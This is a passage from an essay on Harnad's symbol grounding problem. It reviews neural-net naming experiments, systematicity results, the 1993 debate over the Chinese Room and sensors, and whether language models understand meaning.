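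Eight of the ten nets passed by giving the correct new name to at least half of the images of every shape. Three of the ten control nets, which had skipped learning the shapes' names, also passed. Overall, the trained nets were right 92% of the time and the controls 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the controls got every circle and square right and every ellipse and rectangle wrong, as they would if they answered "symmetric" to everything. The task was also fairly easy, because circles and squares were already closer to each other in the hidden units than to the other shapes before training on the word "symmetric" began.

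A second test used Harnad's own example. The nets learned to name horses, turtles, stripes and spots from images, and then learned from names alone that "zebra" goes with "horse" and "stripes", and "sportoise" with "turtle" and "spots". Eight of ten nets could then name both striped horses and spotted turtles, which they had never seen, while none of the ten controls could. Cangelosi and colleagues report that the controls were right only 7% of the time, but the figures they list for the individual controls average about 36%. The count of successful nets is a better guide, and it shows that the zebra example can work in a real mechanism, at least for two new words.

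In 2003 Harnad wrote that nobody had yet shown directly that a description alone can change how things look to people.

Harnad wrote in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002) that "it cannot be linguistic theft all the way down." A learner must therefore ground some words directly, but in 1992 he had been unable to say how many. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), by Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, including Harnad, treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. Repeatedly removing words that define no other remaining word left about 10% of the dictionary. The smallest set of words from which all the others could be reached by definition was about 1%, or some 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000. Every dictionary has a great many such sets, so no particular words have to be the elementary ones. The figure is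 best read as a minimum, since it assumes that a dictionary definition is enough to convey what a word means. Someone who learned "horse" from a definition might still fail to recognise a horse.

### Nets without a separate symbol system

One way Harnad thought he might be wrong was that nets could turn out to need no symbols. The zebra nets do not test this, because they received "horse" and "stripes" as units switched on together, in no order. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would therefore have been identical inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticised this lack of systematicity in 1988.

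Thirty years later, direct tests still favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained nets to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only on its own, but other verbs in many combinations. The nets then got almost none of the new commands containing "jump" right, although anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow "jump twice".

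In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni overcame this failure by changing the training, without adding a symbol system. They trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It could succeed only by picking up meanings from a few examples and recombining them. It then handled new combinations about as well as people did, though it still failed on sentences with more complex structures than those in its training. Large language models now go far beyond such tests. They can follow instructions that nobody has written before and write long programs that work, which they couldn't do if they ignored the order and nesting of symbols.

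It is therefore no longer plausible that nets cannot be systematic in practice. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that the successful nets have learned to implement a symbol system, and researchers would have to examine what happens inside the nets to find out. They could also repeat that being a net does not explain why systematicity is no accident. Lake and Baroni's results partly support this, since whether their net became systematic depended on how they trained it. But training may itself explain why systematicity is no accident. If a mind develops under conditions that reward recombining what it knows, we should expect it to become systematic, even if nothing in its basic design guarantees it.

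Harnad (1994) set a higher standard in *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* He classed anything that reproduces only a fragment of human ability as a toy, and held that nets meant to replace symbols would deserve attention once they made significant progress on the Total Turing Test. Using words systematically is progress on the conversational half of that test, but it does not show whether the same system could recognise and handle the things the words refer to. Language models also receive and produce words, which are symbols. Their success suggests that a mind may not need separate machinery for manipulating symbols, but not that it could do without symbols.

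## The objections of 1993: computation, sensors and meaning

None of these experiments could show whether a net that correctly names a horse means anything by the name. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this in 1993, in a special section of *Think* on "Symbolism versus Connectionism". The guest editors, Powers and Flach, followed the format of Harnad's own journal by printing his reply to each commentary on his position paper. The contributors disagreed about whether neural nets are fundamentally different from programs, whether a mind needs sensors, and how grounding relates to meaning.

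### Nets and programs

Searle aimed the Chinese Room argument at symbol manipulation. Harnad thought that whether it also applied to connectionist nets depended on what one takes a net to be. A net simulated on an ordinary computer, as most were at the time, is a program like any other, and a net that serves as hardware for a symbol system is no more important than silicon would be in the same role. Nets would be a true alternative to symbol systems only if some of their abilities depended on many connected physical units working at the same time.

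Harnad meant his Three Room Argument to show that even this would probably not help. Each room passes the Turing Test in Chinese. The first contains a physical net, the second an ordinary computer that simulates the net state by state, and the third Searle, who carries out the same simulation by hand.

1. Searle does not understand Chinese.
2. The computer runs the same program as Searle. If the program were enough for understanding, he would understand too, so the computer does not understand either.
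3. The physical net goes through the same states as the computer, except that its units work simultaneously. Unless that matters to understanding, the net does not understand either.

Harnad conceded that the last step has a gap. Someone with an independent reason to think that parallel processing is essential to a mind could hold that only the physical net understands. He knew of no such reason, and thought that without one the claim was as arbitrary as insisting that silicon is essential.

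The argument also proves less than Harnad said. In the same paper, he allowed that a computer might understand Chinese because of some special property of its silicon, which Searle's testimony could not rule out. The same is true of the net's material. The argument therefore shows only that a net does not understand merely because of the computation it performs. For anyone who accepts the Chinese Room, that still puts connectionism in the same position as computationalism.

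Searle had his own version for nets, the Chinese Gym, in which a hall of English-speaking men who know no Chinese pass messages as the units of a net would. Harnad thought this was a bad argument because nobody in the gym is the whole system, so nobody can testify that it lacks understanding. Roitblat, in *Computational Grounding*, pointed out that Searle could run around the gym and take each man's place in turn. That would make him the whole system again, much as in Harnad's third room, though Roitblat found neither story compelling. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, also rejected Searle's extension of his argument to nets.

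Searle replied that his gym example was about causes and was never meant to answer the Systems reply. Cocaine affects the brain by interfering with a chemical messenger. Searle imagined simulating this in the gym, with boys as the messenger molecules, desks as the receptors, and wicked witches as the cocaine, pushing the boys away. He asked whether the gym would then feel high. Harnad called the example a red herring, since nets are not models of how drugs work. His better answer was that Searle's inability to imagine how a gym could think proved little, since Harnad could not imagine how a lump of neurons could think either.

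Searle summed up his case as a trilemma. If a net is defined by its computational properties, the Chinese Room argument refutes it. If the definition is purely formal and ignores the physics, the Chinese Gym argument refutes it. If the definition includes physical features such as voltages, the connectionist is no longer discussing computation but speculating about neurobiology. The gym argument is the weak point, for the reason Harnad gave. Kentridge, in *Cognition, Chaos and Non-Deterministic Symbolic Computation*, suggested that nets capable of thought must be chaotic, so that no fixed set of symbolic rules could capture their behaviour. Harnad asked whether simulated chaos would do just as well, in which case Searle could simulate it too.

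Other commentators saw no fundamental difference between nets and programs. Bringsjord held that the two are formally equivalent but still accepted the Three Room Argument. Powers (1993), in *A Grounding of Definition*, thought they differed only in efficiency. A brain-like net might do in seconds what an ordinary computer needs an hour to simulate, but a fast enough computer would get the same result in the same time. He also bet that for any net running on an ordinary computer, someone could write a conventional program that did the job at least as efficiently. Nobody has done this for anything like a modern language model, though Powers could answer that such a program exists in principle. Harnad had little reason to object, because his model does not require nets to be fundamentally different from programs.

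Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, defended nets without rejecting computation. In a conventional program, the tokens the rules manipulate also carry the meaning, as when one token stands for horses. In a net of Smolensky's kind, the program manipulates numbers for single units, while any meaning belongs to patterns over many units. Chalmers wrote in an online discussion that most connectionists still believe the right program is enough for a mind, and disagree only about which class of programs that is.

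This weakens the comparison with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because no one would expect a single unit's number to mean anything. But Harnad held that the level at which Searle works makes no difference, because Searle could do the arithmetic for every unit and still not understand Chinese. Chalmers needs some form of the Systems reply to claim that the patterns in Searle's calculations understand Chinese when Searle doesn't.

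### Real and simulated sensors

Harnad thought that sense organs, unlike nets, gave a principled way out of Searle's argument. Suppose a robot able to pass the Total Turing Test is looking at a statue of the Buddha. To show that the robot doesn't really see the statue, Searle would have to do everything it does without seeing the statue himself. If he receives only the output of the robot's camera, he does only part of what the robot does, so his failure to see the statue proves nothing. Harnad accepted the Systems reply in this case. If Searle looks at the statue himself, he does the camera's job as well, but then he sees the statue.

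This protects the robot from one refutation, but it doesn't show that sensors help to produce a mind. Searle responded, "Maybe so, but who cares?" He thought Harnad had picked sensors because they block the argument, not because of anything known about brains. Harnad replied that much of the nervous system deals with sensing and movement. Another problem is that the example switches from understanding to seeing. Searle could see the statue and still not know the Chinese word for it. The robot's word is connected to what its camera receives, but the two sides disagree about whether such a connection amounts to understanding.

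In *Computationalism, Neural Networks and Minds, Analog or Otherwise*, the computer scientist Dyer (1993) raised two awkward cases for Harnad's view. In the first, a machine can read and understand Harnad's paper, but its eyes and other sensors are then disconnected. On Harnad's view, it would no longer have a mind. In the second, the machine is connected to a virtual world, so it has plenty of sensory experience but no physical sensors.

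Harnad accepted the first result, on the assumption (which he doubted) that a symbol system with a few trivial sensors could pass the Total Turing Test. He found it no stranger than the idea that reprogramming a computer from simulating planets to simulating a pen pal would give it a mind. He argued that a real person or robot can think while interacting with a virtual world, but if the robot is virtual too, there are only symbols that we can interpret as a robot in a world. Powers suggested that one could unplug such a robot from its simulation and connect it to real equipment. Harnad agreed that a perfect simulation might provide the blueprint for a real robot, but held that only the real one would be grounded.

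Harnad's model allows for the fact that people keep thinking when they close their eyes. He held that we are our sensors together with their "analog extensions", the further physical processes inside the brain that work on what the senses deliver. But his argument then depends on those inner processes rather than on the sensors. The Buddha example shows that a program cannot replace a camera, but it does not rule out a program taking over once the camera's signal enters the machine.

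McDermott (1993), in *The Digital Computer as Red Herring*, thought that connecting symbols to the world was easy. Any transducer would do, even a teletype with a sighted person at the other end. He thought the hard part was to say what symbols and meaning are without relying on an observer. A weather program refers to a storm because meteorologists find it convenient to read it that way, but McDermott wanted reference to depend instead on the right kind of causal link between storms and symbols.

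Harnad challenged him to turn his computer into an optical sensor by programming alone. Attaching a sensor would not count, since attaching a furnace would equally turn the computer into a furnace. This is a good reply to the claim that sensing is computation, but it does not address the teletype. Harnad could have said that the person at the other end does all the recognising, so the machine still receives only words.

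Hayes (1993), in *Computers Don't Follow Instructions*, gave a worked example of a grounded program. A digital camera turns light into an electrical charge and lets the charge leak away at a fixed rate, while a clock counts the ticks until it has gone. The count represents the brightness of the light, and because the computer stores numbers in the same form, a symbol in its program can refer to brightness. This is ordinary engineering, and it doesn't require the rest of the machine to be analog. Harnad granted that the camera is grounded "in a trivial sense", but would not say that it has beliefs about light. In his view, only the full range of human abilities would narrow down what a machine's inner states could be about. That reply makes grounding a matter of scale, and it does not rebut Hayes's point that the machinery behind the sensor could be a program.

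Hayes also denied that Searle really implements the program he follows. He argued that machine code acts on a computer as punched cards act on a mechanical loom, whereas Searle reads instructions and decides to obey them. Harnad found it suspicious that a program would produce a mind only in hardware that does not already have one. But he conceded that the Chinese Room argument would need to be reconsidered if Hayes could give a non-arbitrary test for what counts as running a program.

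In *The Ubiquity of Computation*, the philosopher Dietrich (1993) argued that every process, including thinking, is a computation. He reasoned that we can measure any physical system only to a limited precision, so we can describe at most countably many of its states, and some program will describe all of its behaviour. Harnad agreed that a computer can simulate every process but denied that every process is a computation. A simulated furnace, for example, does not get hot. If furnaces were computations too, computationalism would not explain what is special about minds.

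Dietrich replied that this contrast begs the question. A simulated fire burns nothing, but a computer that simulates someone adding two numbers does add them. The dispute is over whether thinking is more like heat or more like addition. The furnace example cannot settle this, so Harnad has to rely on the Chinese Room argument instead.

Three commentators objected to the word "analog". MacLennan, in *Grounding Analog Computers*, pointed out that people have to interpret the continuous quantities in an analog computer just as they interpret digital symbols. Honavar, in *A Note on the Symbol Grounding Problem and its Solution*, argued that the important contrast is between formal and physical systems, since physicists have not settled whether the world is continuous. He thought that the transfer of energy between a system and its surroundings grounds its symbols. Roitblat described a watch that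 is digital inside but shows moving hands on a digital display, so it might as well be analog for telling the time.

Harnad accepted that the states of an analog computer are normally ungrounded, but thought some were easier to ground, such as the level of mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature. He told Roitblat that a simulated waterfall will never be wet, however fine the approximation. This is true, but a digital camera is a physical device that converts real light into numbers, not a simulation. The three critics seem right that continuity is irrelevant. Harnad's argument supports requiring real contact with the world, and whether the inner copies must also be analog is a separate empirical question.

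### What grounding adds to meaning

Searle's main objection was that "grounding" is either another name for the content of thoughts, which makes the new word unnecessary, or something else, which makes it irrelevant to the study of the mind.

Harnad took the second option but did not accept its conclusion. "Grounding does not equal meaning," he wrote in his reply to Honavar. He recognized only one kind of meaning, the kind a conscious thinker has in mind when thinking that the cat is on the mat. A robot could pass the Total Turing Test without having a mind, and its symbols would then be connected to cats but have no meaning. Harnad admitted that nobody can prove grounding is necessary or sufficient for meaning. He was betting that a robot with all our abilities would have a mind.

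This is a large concession, because Harnad had introduced the grounding problem as the problem of how symbols can mean something to the system itself, and on his own account grounding does not guarantee that they do. Grounding does connect symbols to things without depending on an interpreter, since the robot would go on picking out cats whether or not anyone understood its word for them. This is a smaller achievement, but it still matters, because a theory of mind has to explain how words get attached to the right things even if it cannot explain experience.

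Searle and Bringsjord thought behaviour was the wrong evidence. Bringsjord said he had better reason to believe that his wife was conscious than that a robot was, because she has a human brain. Harnad doubted that anyone knows enough about other people's brains to rely on that. He also asked how Searle would find out which of the brain's powers matter, except by seeing which ones a machine needs to do what people do. In *The TTT is not the Final Word*, Fetzer objected that two systems could behave alike but differ inside. He held that a sign's meaning lies in how it disposes a system to behave. Harnad answered that a full description of what makes the robot succeed would be a theory of its internal workings.

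The argument continued that year at a symposium of the Cognitive Science Society. Christiansen and Chater (1993) argued in *Symbol Grounding* that Harnad had rediscovered the old philosophical problem of how basic words refer to things, along with its difficulties. One difficulty is explaining error. Suppose that "person" means whatever reliably sets off the person detector. If the detector also responds to certain shadows at night, the word seems to mean "person or pattern of shadows", so responding to a shadow would not count as a mistake.

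One possible solution is to let the training period fix the meaning, but any finite set of examples fits many different concepts. Another is to count only detections made in good viewing conditions. But one can't say which conditions are good without already knowing what the word means, since daylight is good for detecting persons and night is good for detecting persons-or-shadows.

Harnad replied with his mushroom world, where sickness and hunger provide a standard of error independent of the detector. This standard works less well for words whose misuse has no such consequences, and it cannot distinguish two concepts that have always led to the same results. Harnad accepted that correlation alone cannot fix what the basic words mean, and said the rest of the system had to help.

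Christiansen and Chater's other objection concerned words for things that don't exist, such as "peekaboo unicorn". If such words get their meaning from definitions, they argued, then any word without a definition must refer to something real, and we could discover what exists by studying language. They thought the only way to avoid this conclusion was to say that every word has a definition, which nobody believes. This argument seems too quick, because in Harnad's model people learn the undefined words from examples, so it is no surprise that the examples exist. The psychological evidence they cite is more troubling, because it suggests that hardly any ordinary words have definitions, and the model relies on definitions for everything beyond the elementary names.

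Touretzky (1993), in *The Hearts of Symbols*, did not care whether Harnad was right. He thought that cognitive scientists should study how people extend symbols by analogy and leave grounding to philosophers. In daily conversation, he argued, people use "heart" almost entirely as a metaphor, as in artichoke hearts or the heart of an argument, and a device that recognises the organ would do nothing to explain this. Harnad doubted that anyone could reach the metaphorical uses without a firm grasp of the literal one.

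### Language models

Language models now use "heart" in all these ways, and many learned to do so from text alone. This favours Touretzky, at least on performance. It also counts against Powers, who expected that any machine able to pass the written test would also have robotic abilities, real or virtual. Harnad had suspected that ungrounded symbol systems could not do certain things, but he called this a conjecture on which nothing else depended.

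In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) says he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do, but he still holds that it does not understand, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding to connect its words to the things they refer to. He suspects that its success comes from "benign 'biases'", constraints in language itself that emerge only in enormous quantities of text. In 1990 he had thought that all of Chinese literature would help a learner no more than a dictionary. That was wrong about performance but is still disputed as a claim about meaning, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided".

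*Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text mirror the world, and that language models already understand in an elementary sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that these models duplicate understanding rather than just simulate it, a claim that revives Dietrich's dispute with Harnad.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a more detailed case. Harnad raised his problem for classical symbol systems, but as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a similar one arises for models trained only on text. Mollo and Millière call it the vector grounding problem, since these models compute with vectors (lists of numbers). They argue that reference is what matters. Roughly, an inner state is about horses if it carries information about horses and training preserved it because that information helped.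 When human raters reward true answers, the world affects which states training preserves, even though the model has never sensed the world. On this view, sensors are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

The proposal resembles Harnad's mushroom world, except that the corrections reach the model through people. It also resembles McDermott's teletype. Harnad could object that the people are doing the grounding, since a model that receives only text cannot pick out a cat for itself. But many current models also accept images and can name the cat in a photograph. That gives them something like Hayes's camera, which Harnad considered trivial grounding. By his standard, these models would still have to match everything people do with the objects they talk about. Even then he could not be certain that they understood. He also allowed in 1993 that an ungrounded system might have meanings,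 so he cannot be certain he is right to deny that ChatGPT understands.
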